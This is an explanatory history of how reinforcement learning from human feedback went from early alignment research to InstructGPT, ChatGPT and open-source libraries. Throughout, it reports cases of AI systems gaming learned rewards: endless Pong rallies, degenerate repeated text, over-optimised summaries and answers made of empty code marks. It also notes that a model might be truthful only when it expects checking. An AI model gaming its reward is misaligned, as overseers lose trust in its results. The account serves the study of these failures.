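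In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no score, and landed upright each time. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Each result with human feedback on the robotics and Atari tasks came from a single training run, so the experiments show that the method can work but are weaker evidence of how reliably it does.

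The human feedback had to continue throughout training. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the program's behaviour changed until the reward model could no longer rate it accurately. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. This resembles the reward hacking in *Concrete Problems*, except that the faulty reward now came from a model of human judgement.

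Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the American minimum wage. At those prices, saving more human time would not have made the method much cheaper. The preference method soon entered general accounts of the field, such as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes it and the cooperative game under "reward learning". Christiano and colleagues had presented their work as a step towards resolving worries about misalignment, and cited Bostrom, but the method was equally usable for purposes unrelated to safety, such as training a robot to do backflips. OpenAI began applying it to language models in 2019.

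### Prosaic alignment

Christiano had already explained why he worked on methods like these. He introduced the term "prosaic AGI" in November 2016, shortly before he finished a doctorate in learning theory and, according to AXRP, went on to work on alignment at OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. It would be prosaic if developers built it with roughly the techniques they already had, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance (more than 10%) of this.

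He expected such a system would probably learn by reinforcement, and so by maximising something people could measure. He imagined a company run by a program that had learned to maximise profit. It might outcompete human firms at making goods, but also at extortion and influencing governments. The shareholders might benefit as long as they could control the program, but no one knew how to train it to pursue what they actually wanted.

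Christiano was replying to the view that safety research should wait until people know what advanced AI looks like, as in Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. If AGI might be "prosaic", meaning built from existing techniques, researchers already had a rough idea of what they would have to align. Christiano thought that most of what they would learn while building it, such as the details of network design, would not help much with alignment, so the problem was nearly as easy to work on in 2016 as it would be later. He also thought that alignment work would matter most if powerful AI arrived soon, which was when it was most likely to be prosaic.

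Some researchers at MIRI believed that nobody could align such a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since this means ruling out every possible approach. Even if the MIRI researchers were right, he argued, strong evidence that they were would be valuable, because it might persuade developers to agree on another way of building AI. This is a good reason to try, as long as the attempts do not bring dangerous systems closer. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that they did.

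### The reward-modelling agenda

Christiano wrote in 2016 that no approach to alignment was "shovel-ready", meaning that nobody could yet write the code for one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They described their research programme, based on learned reward models, as "shovel-ready", but meant only that it was ready for experiments.

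This definition covers ordinary software as well as superintelligence, whereas in 2014 MIRI had used "aligned" only for machines smarter than people. Leike and colleagues gave BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, as one example of a misaligned objective, because a system trained to maximise it directly can produce poor translations. They still wanted methods that would work for machines smarter than people, but a researcher could now study misalignment in a translation program.

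They assumed, first, that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data. Most people can work out what others want, and neural networks had learned to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. They also assumed that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, checking that a route visits every town exactly once is quick, but finding such a route can take an extremely long time. This second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, though it may hold if the system also has to explain its answer.

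Some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. Leike and colleagues proposed training simpler agents to help, a method they called recursive reward modelling. For example, a developer training an agent to write fantasy novels would be very slow to judge its work if she had to read every novel in full. She could first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and use their reports to judge the novels. The resulting agent could then help her judge something harder. The method resembles a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people directly below.

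Researchers did not know whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow from one round to the next. The assistants also had to cover everything that mattered. If none of them checked whether the story made sense, the agent might write grammatical nonsense. This problem resembles Russell's warning about variables the objective leaves out.

Leike and colleagues listed five challenges: getting enough feedback, judging unfamiliar situations, reward hacking, preventing unacceptable outcomes during training, and getting the agent to do what even a correct reward model rewards. They already had evidence of reward hacking from an earlier Atari experiment, in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The predicted score kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. The learned rewards matched the true scores well in some games, such as Beamrider, but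 poorly in others, including Breakout. Leike and colleagues wrote that agents exploiting a faulty reward model was possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

They thought the alternatives also had serious gaps. In their view, the cooperative game only shifted the difficulty to specifying the robot's starting beliefs about what the human might want. It also assumed that people know their own reward function, in which case they could simply program it into the robot. They wrote that even complete solutions to the problems in MIRI's mathematical agenda would leave open how to align an actual system.

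They presented their proposal as a way to learn whether reward modelling could work for more capable systems, and stressed that carrying it out would not necessarily produce aligned agents. They considered only one agent with one user, and left out the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They wrote that these questions were obviously important, but that the method did not depend on the answers as long as people could supply enough feedback. Gabriel later questioned whether the technical and moral parts of the problem can be separated so cleanly.

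They also could not yet show that an agent trained this way was aligned. They suggested testing it, inspecting its internal workings and proving mathematically that it had certain properties, with the eventual aim of a safety certificate that would convince an outsider. They reported "a dire lack" of theoretical guarantees for the neural networks in common use.

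## Language models make alignment a practical problem, 2019–2022

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it could attempt a new task without further training from a text description, usually with a few examples. It wrote news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones, but it was much worse at following a plain instruction.

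In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. It had learned to predict text from the internet, where writing assignments often appear in lists, so more assignments were a sensible continuation. The team chose this prompt because it showed the problem clearly, but did not select among GPT-3's answers.

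In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger argues that models like GPT-3 showed that getting a system to do what people want is a separate problem from making it more capable. He recalls that alignment went almost overnight from seeming like nonsense to being a central problem in AI. Inside OpenAI the change was more gradual, because a few researchers there were already training language models on human preferences in 2019.

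### Cheerful prose and the penalty for drifting

Paul Christiano and his colleagues had used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, applied the method to GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They did so partly for safety reasons, because proposals such as recursive reward modelling need people and AI systems to discuss difficult questions, and people mostly express complicated values in words.

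Their first tasks were to continue a passage from a novel either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. Contractors saw four continuations and chose the best. After about 5,000 of these choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

A reward model for cheerfulness does not check whether the text makes sense. In one trial, a program that rated the mood of product reviews supplied the reward, and nothing else restrained the model. It continued a sentence about a woman's love with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty when the model moved too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. The quantity to maximise was

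R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *r* is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would give that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model would. The logarithm of their ratio, or log-ratio, is large if training has made the answer much more likely. The number β sets how much the log-ratio counts against the answer.

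Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has to continue a sad scene cheerfully. In one continuation, a friend arrives with soup. The reward model scores it 1.0, and its log-ratio is 1, so training has made it about 2.7 times as likely. The other continuation is a string of happy words. It scores 1.4, but its log-ratio is 6, so training has made it about 400 times as likely. Subtracting β times the log-ratio from each score leaves 0.9 for the soup continuation and 0.8 for the happy words, so the continuation with the lower reward-model score has the higher total. If β is 0.03, the totals are 0.97 and 1.22, and the happy words have the higher total.

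Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. If β is too small, the model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, and if it is too large, the model learns very little. Song's 2026 survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, still uses the formula as the general statement of the problem.

A programming error showed how much depended on these two terms. It reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people liked least. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed fluent. The contractors had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when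 it had finished. They suggested giving every contractor a way to stop a training run, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota production line.

### Learning to summarise

The same team also trained GPT-2 to summarise, using 60,000 comparisons. Contractors preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the original, and a program that copied the first three sentences did even better.

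Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model and found 29 accurate from the trained model, against 6 from the original. They suspected that some contractors looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned what the contractors rewarded, even though the researchers had not meant to train a model to copy.

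Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with larger models and paid much more attention to the contractors who labelled the data. The earlier team had collected judgements continuously during training, so careless ones could affect the model before anyone noticed. Stiennon and colleagues sent out comparisons in large batches, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

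"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) described language models trained on 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback did better still, and it also summarized news articles well without having been trained to do so.

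Some of this advantage came from the models trained on feedback writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over imitation. The experiment also doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations, because collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours and the team could not afford an equal quantity of carefully written summaries for another model to imitate.

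Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize against a reward model by training a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties. At first people liked the summaries more. With further optimization, the predicted score kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Researchers had seen the same effect in Atari games. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When contractors improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

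### Helpful, honest and harmless

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, GPT-3 and both of the summary projects. The company's first alignment paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), argued that people who can work on a problem directly should do so unless they have a good reason not to. Alignment researchers had such a reason until large language models arrived, because they had no highly capable general-purpose system to study.

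Askell and colleagues argued that an aligned assistant would do less of the harm that AI was already causing, in response to people who thought alignment was a distraction from that harm. They shared other researchers' worry that very capable systems would pose a different kind of problem, but thought the best preparation was to start by aligning existing systems. If everyone kept failing even at that, they thought, it would be a strong argument for more caution about building larger models.

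Askell and colleagues defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and, when it claims to be 80% confident, is right 80% of the time. A harmless one politely refuses to help build a bomb. They said they chose these words partly because they were easy to remember, and admitted that the words were ambiguous and sometimes conflicted. They considered adding a fourth, "handleable", for a system that accepts correction, but left it out. Handleability is close to the corrigibility that MIRI had studied.

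Their first method needed no training. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations, totaling 4,600 words, between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. They put this text in front of each user's question so that the model would continue in the same manner. None of the conversations included a refusal, but the models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, often avoided harmful replies.

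It was hard to measure how well this worked. The researchers wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and the models did best on the ones about honesty. The researchers found this ironic because the same models made things up in conversation. A model may recognise the more honest of two answers but not give it when asked an open question.

Another experiment helps explain why the laboratories preferred comparisons to demonstrations. When answers ranged from poor to excellent, as with summaries, a model trained on comparisons was much better at picking out good ones than a model trained only to imitate good examples. Much of what people ask an assistant for has answers that vary in this way. There was little difference between the models when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes or fails its tests.

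### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in general, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. Their procedure became the standard description of RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors write good answers to prompts, for example a story about a wise frog for someone who asks for one. The developers train GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The team used about 13,000 prompts.
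2. **Comparisons.** The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks between four and nine of them. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, so this is much quicker than showing people one pair at a time. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. **Reward model.** A second model learns to predict which answer in each pair the contractor preferred, using the same formula as the Atari experiments. It had 6 billion parameters, because larger ones could be unstable in training.
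4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first step answers about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the model to raise the score minus the penalty. The model from the first step also serves as the reference model.

People give judgements only in the first two steps, and the reward model alone scores the answers in the last. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the later steps.

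Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model (175 billion parameters) to those from a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Some of that gap arose because GPT-3 needed a cleverly written prompt to follow instructions, so two of the researchers each spent an hour writing one, and the team used the better attempt. Even with that prompt added to GPT-3, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

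The most striking result was that contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, both with and without that extra text. The chart behind this claim ranks the models by how often contractors preferred each one's answers to those of a third model, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained only on demonstrations. The claim does not mean that the small model was better than this third model or the largest InstructGPT. Training on preferences also did not make the small model better at everything. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

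The larger InstructGPT models did improve on that test. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and it still made simple mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it suggested several possible reasons. It also tended to hedge when the answer was obvious, perhaps because contractors had instructions to reward humility.

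Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors whose preferences they had used were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, following instructions that OpenAI had written. A separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much, so it had not simply learned the tastes of a few people. But this second group came from the same labour suppliers, so its ratings are weak evidence of how the wider public would have judged the model.

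The team could not measure honesty directly, because that requires knowing what a model believes, and nobody could determine this from its internal workings. Instead, they measured whether its statements were true. This measure is useful to customers, but it would not detect a model that told the truth only because it expected someone to check.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that their training made GPT-3 worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this loss of performance an "alignment tax". If aligning a model makes it noticeably less capable, a company has a reason to sell the unaligned version instead, and the safety method may go unused.

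Increasing β greatly lowered the model's score from the reward model, and performance on two of the tests never fully recovered. It worked better to mix in some of GPT-3's original training, so that the model kept learning to predict ordinary text while it learned from the reward model. This removed most of the drop in performance, although InstructGPT remained somewhat behind GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests.

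Alignment also required little extra computing. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Since contractors preferred even the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3, the team concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for the kinds of tasks their customers had.

At Anthropic, aligning a model sometimes improved its performance instead of reducing it. Prompting with the 14 conversations made small models worse at writing code but made the two largest ones better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that this training improved results on almost all its language tests and worked well alongside training for special skills such as programming.

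This gave companies a reason to adopt the method even if they had no interest in safety. It also reassured safety researchers, who had worried that developers would refuse to accept the trade-offs of making models safer. But the results came only from fairly light training of models that were much less capable than people at most things. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still involve significant trade-offs.

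### Harmlessness, and feedback from a model

The greatest limitation of InstructGPT, according to its developers, was that it usually did what users asked even if this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. Contractors had put helpfulness first during training because the team had postponed the difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

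Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, contractors tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, a practice called red teaming, and then marked the less harmful of two replies. About every week, the team retrained both the reward model and the assistant on new comparisons. This kept the reward model's training data close to the assistant's current behaviour. Researchers on the first summary project had wanted continuous feedback for the same reason.

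They also found that the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the model's distance from its starting point. They measured this distance by the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. To double the gain in reward, a team had to let the model move about four times as far.

Red teaming requires people to read harmful replies. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, described a way to train a model to be less harmful without human judgements of harm. The researchers started with a model that had been trained, using human feedback, only to be helpful. They gave it a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and had it criticise and revise its own answers. If it had explained how to break into a neighbour's house, for example, it might criticise the answer for aiding a crime and replace it with a refusal. A model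 also used the principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful, and these judgements replaced the contractors' comparisons.

Outsiders can read a list of principles much more easily than tens of thousands of clicks, and they can object to a particular line. But the company still writes the list, and if a model misinterprets a principle, the assistant it trains will learn the same error.

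### How the papers used the word "alignment"

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues described a "misalignment" between training a model to imitate human text and their goal of producing good summaries. Imitation training treats an invented fact and an unusual synonym as similar errors, although readers do not. They added that their work was partly a response to long-term worries about AI systems that do not do what people want, so they used "misalignment" to cover both a poor summary of a Reddit post and a possible catastrophe.

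Ouyang and colleagues defined an aligned model as one that acts as its user intends, following the 2018 reward-modelling agenda. In practice, they also used Anthropic's criteria that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Citing Bostrom, they conceded that their approach did not address problems that would arise only with systems more capable than people. But they argued that it let them find out what worked, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems would need RLHF as a component.

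A month later, Bai and colleagues wrote of "alignment training", so the word now described something developers do to a model. In 2026, Song defined "alignment tuning" as a phase of post-training and discussed it almost entirely as a matter of data and algorithms. A student who came across the word "alignment" in these papers could reasonably take it to mean the stage after pre-training.

Some of the people who described their work on language models as alignment had been alignment researchers for years. Christiano was an author of both OpenAI summary papers and of the InstructGPT paper, and Jan Leike, who had led the work on the 2018 agenda, was one of InstructGPT's two team leaders. They were carrying out their earlier proposals on the most capable models they could get. The method worked well enough that other people wanted to use it for their own reasons.

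### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could type a question. In its announcement, the company called the model a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same training method, with slight differences in how it collected the data. For the demonstrations, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant.

Before ChatGPT, most people who had used a model trained on human preferences were researchers or OpenAI's customers. ChatGPT let millions of people see what that training did. Krueger credits alignment techniques with turning such models into products that people could use "without any cleverness", though how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF is still disputed. For machine-learning researchers, ChatGPT's popularity also meant that the best-known AI system in the world depended on a method from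 alignment research.

The announcement also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and was too wordy. OpenAI said the wrong answers were hard to fix, partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. It attributed the wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because those looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimisation, a problem that Stiennon and colleagues had measured two years earlier.

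## The first open-source tools for training on human preferences, 2020–2023

After OpenAI described how it had trained InstructGPT, other researchers knew roughly how to repeat the work, but few had the expensive hardware, reliable software and tens of thousands of human judgements it required. Between 2020 and 2023, companies, universities and volunteers released free code and data that removed much of this difficulty. By April 2023, someone with a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) could run the whole procedure on a model with several billion parameters.

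### What made RLHF hard to copy

Most of the trouble came from the reinforcement-learning step, which can keep four models in memory at once. Three of these are the model being trained, the reference model and the reward model. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used, also needs a critic, which predicts how much reward an answer will earn. PPO compares this prediction with the actual score to determine whether the answer was better or worse than expected.

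Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, published a guide to its software, *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, that gives the memory needed to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Each parameter takes 2 bytes, and a common training algorithm stores another 8 bytes per parameter to work out how to adjust it. That makes 70 GB, while the largest A100, a GPU that many laboratories used, had 80 GB. A frozen reference model of the same size takes another 14 GB, so the two models alone need 84 GB, more than one A100 can hold.

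Writing the answers is also slow. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues explain in *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) that it involves only about a fifth of the computation but can take up much of the time. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer of 256 tokens takes 256 runs of the model. Training on the finished answer takes only a few runs, because the model can process all the tokens together. Yao and colleagues estimated that existing software often used less than 5% of what the hardware could do.

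Even with enough hardware, PPO was unstable. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022) suspected that a main cause was the number of choices the model had at each step. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, far more options than a player has in an Atari game. They also wrote that researchers had not agreed on whether reinforcement learning was worth the trouble compared with collecting more examples for a model to imitate.

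### TRL, RL4LMs and trlX

OpenAI published the code for its 2019 experiments, but had written it for GPT-2. In 2020 Leandro von Werra began a more general library called TRL, short for Transformer Reinforcement Learning, after the type of neural network behind most language models. According to the citation file of Hugging Face's *TRL*, the library was designed to train transformers with PPO. Von Werra built it on Hugging Face's existing software for loading published models, so it worked with most of them without code changes. One of its standard examples trains GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a program that rates the mood of a text to provide the reward.

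In spring 2023, TRL's code was still in von Werra's personal account. Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rm-peft*, which describes a reward model trained with TRL, links to the code there. TRL later became an official Hugging Face project.

In October 2022, Sifa and colleagues released RL4LMs, a library that offered PPO and three other reinforcement-learning algorithms. They said that a lack of open software and shared tests had held the field back, and that nobody could compare methods with InstructGPT's because OpenAI had not published its data. They therefore included seven tasks for comparing algorithms, among them translation and summarising news. Rewards came from automatic measures of quality, so users did not need to hire people to rate the output.

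They also proposed a more stable version of PPO. At each step it chooses only among the most likely tokens, just enough of them to reach a set total probability. In their experiments, a model with 220 million parameters, trained first on examples and then with this algorithm, outperformed one with 3 billion parameters trained only on examples. This was encouraging for groups with little computing power. But the algorithm picks the likely tokens with an older copy of the model, which it updates from time to time, so it has to keep one more model in memory.

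The same month, CarperAI released trlX, which it based on TRL but designed for much larger models. CarperAI was a new lab within EleutherAI, an online research collective known for publishing open language models and training data. The collective had set it up to work on RLHF, according to *EleutherAI* (2022). CarperAI's developers explained in Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on replicating OpenAI's work on summaries, that many published RLHF results could be reproduced only at large scale.

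The standard version of trlX could train models with up to 20 billion parameters, according to CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, and a version built on Nvidia's software could train larger ones. The user supplied a function that scored each text, and the score did not have to involve human preferences. In the simplest example in CarperAI's instructions, the score is the number of times the word "cats" appears in the text.

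CarperAI also offered an alternative to PPO that learns from a fixed collection of already scored texts, so the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) reported that this worked about as well as methods like PPO and was easier to run. A later record of CarperAI's library, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, shows that its developers had not updated the code for more than two years.

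### Fitting the models onto fewer chips

TRL and trlX made the code easier to write, but a full copy of a large model still took up too much memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers had introduced in 2021, greatly reduced the memory needed by freezing the original model and training a small set of added numbers.

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, *W*. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in the table. LoRA leaves *W* alone and, apart from a constant factor, replaces it with

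W + BA

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the two together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The training algorithm needs its extra memory only for these. The restriction is that BA can represent only fairly simple changes to *W*, but for fine-tuning this is often enough.

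Developers could save more memory by storing the frozen model less precisely, at 1 byte per parameter instead of 2. Hugging Face's rule of thumb was that the two methods together needed 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model would then take less than 10 GB instead of 70, though longer texts and larger batches would need more.

LoRA also lets RLHF use the same frozen copy of a model for training and as the reference model. The reference model has to be the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which is exactly what remains without LoRA's added numbers. In March 2023, Hugging Face published instructions for using RLHF on a model with 20 billion parameters with a consumer GPU that had 24 GB of memory. At 1 byte per parameter, the frozen model takes up 20 GB of that.

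In April 2023, Microsoft's DeepSpeed team released DeepSpeed-Chat to make training on human preferences faster. The team advertised it as "easy, fast and affordable" training for models like ChatGPT (DeepSpeed, 2023). The software switches the model between an arrangement that is efficient for writing answers and one that is efficient for training. A single script runs all three stages of InstructGPT's procedure: imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

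Yao and colleagues reported the following times and prices for the reinforcement-learning stage, using Microsoft's cloud service:

| Model size | GPUs (80 GB each) | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 8 | 9 hours | $290 |
| 66 billion | 8 | 2.1 days | $1,620 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 20 hours | $5,120 |

A university group could afford the first of these. Even the last, for a model as large as GPT-3, cost less than many pieces of laboratory equipment. The figures cover a single pass through about 132,000 prompts, each with an answer of 256 tokens. They exclude the cost of collecting human judgements and of earlier failed runs. In Yao and colleagues' full examples, the reward model had 350 million parameters, compared with 6 billion for InstructGPT's. To show the quality of the result, they gave a short conversation in which the assistant explains Microsoft to a six-year-old,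 which is weak evidence that the cheaper version worked as well as OpenAI's.

### Free preference data

Most outside groups could not pay for tens of thousands of comparisons. In 2022 Anthropic published many of the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements it had collected to train its own assistant, and they became a standard dataset for testing new methods. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, an issue of a newsletter on training language models, describes the data as noisy. It reports tests in which training a 13-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data raised its score by 1.3 points, while training on a newer dataset made largely by AI systems raised it by 2.9.

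OpenAssistant, a project run with the non-profit group LAION, built another dataset by asking volunteers to write requests and replies, and to rank the replies. On 15 April 2023, it released more than 50,000 pairs of instructions and responses in several languages, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Its organisers wanted a fully open alternative to services like ChatGPT.

The cheapest source of preference data was judgements that people had already made for other reasons. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. Its best-known site is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Readers vote for answers they find useful, and the person who asked the question can mark one as accepted. If one answer has 40 votes and another has 3, a developer can treat this as a preference for the answer with 40, though the votes may partly reflect which answer was posted first or who wrote it.

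### StackLLaMA

On 5 April 2023, Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada and colleagues at Hugging Face, including von Werra, published *StackLlama*, a tutorial that used these votes to train a model with 7 billion parameters. They started from LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had made available to researchers that year, and trained it with TRL and LoRA. They proceeded as follows:

1. **Prepare the votes.** For each question, they compared answers by their number of votes and whether the questioner had accepted them. Some questions had dozens of answers, so they took at most ten pairs from each question to prevent a few popular ones from dominating the data.
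2. **Continue the original training.** LLaMA practised predicting the text of Stack Exchange questions and answers for a few thousand steps. This made it familiar with the subject before anyone tried to improve its answers. Beeching and colleagues then merged the numbers that LoRA had added into the model.
3. **Train the reward model.** A second copy of LLaMA learned from 100,000 pairs to predict which answer had ranked higher. It used the same loss as the Atari experiments of 2017. Another 50,000 pairs served as a test.
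4. **Apply reinforcement learning.** PPO trained the model to earn higher scores from the reward model, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The resulting model was trained to write answers that Stack Exchange users would vote for. Beeching and colleagues described the last step as a way to "align the model with how we want to interact with it". By that standard, a model could count as aligned even if no one had checked whether it was honest or would let people correct it.

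They acknowledged that PPO was still hard to use, and that the final model had taken many experiments and failed runs. In rare cases the reward suddenly rose while the model's answers contained little except the punctuation that marks a block of code. Answers containing code usually got more votes, so the reward model had learned to favour the marks even when there was no code between them. They expected the penalty to prevent most of these cases.

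Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that the penalty for drifting from the reference model can become negative. The penalty is based on the model's log-ratio to the reference model, which is never negative on average when the model picks each token strictly according to its own probabilities. But text-generation software often changes how tokens are picked, for example by preventing an answer from ending before it reaches a minimum length, and the average can then fall below zero. Since the software subtracts the penalty from the reward, a negative penalty raises the reward, and the model may learn to drift instead of staying close to where it started.

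StackLLaMA was not completely open either. Meta's licence did not let Hugging Face redistribute LLaMA, so Hugging Face published only the weights that LoRA had added. Anyone who wanted to use them had to apply to Meta for LLaMA itself. *Llama-se-rl-peft*, Hugging Face's description of the model, warned that the model could give wrong answers or copy old ones word for word. It also said that the votes probably reflected the tastes of people like those who answered a Stack Overflow survey, most of whom were white or European men aged 25 to 34, many of them in the United States. People who answer surveys may differ from people who vote, but this is still a narrow group to represent human preferences in general.

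Beeching and colleagues told readers that they would still have to evaluate the trained model and compare it with others before putting it to practical use, but their tutorial gave people an example to copy. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk later trained a model with only 125 million parameters on Stack Overflow scores. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Question Answering in Programming domain using Public Community Scoring*, reported improvements that made the model comparable to one more than 20 times its size.

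Reproducing OpenAI's own findings took longer. In March 2024, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues claimed the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's 2020 results on summaries improved with model size, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They listed more than 20 software details that a developer had to get right. TRL was four years old by then, and several of the researchers worked at Hugging Face, so the delay suggests that the written descriptions and public code had left out a good deal of practical knowledge.

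### Safety, research and the wish for an open ChatGPT

CarperAI gave the clearest safety motive. In an October 2022 announcement, it said it aimed to improve the "performance and safety" of large language models, and described RLHF as a way to make them safer and easier to use. It promised to release an open model trained to follow instructions, so that academics and start-ups could study and build on it. It also hoped to spread such models as widely as Stable Diffusion had spread image generation. The company behind Stable Diffusion backed EleutherAI, according to TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune release large language models*. The announcement doesn't show how much safety, product quality and open access each mattered to the people doing the work.

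Sifa and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning was practical for language tasks at all. They wrote throughout about "aligning" models with human preferences, but in most of their tasks this meant raising the score on an automatic measure of translation or summary quality. Yao and colleagues said they were working "in the spirit of democratizing ChatGPT-like models". Another reason some academics wanted open versions was that research based on a company's product depends on what that company chooses to reveal. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) reviewed the risks of relying on such products and surveyed the first open alternatives.

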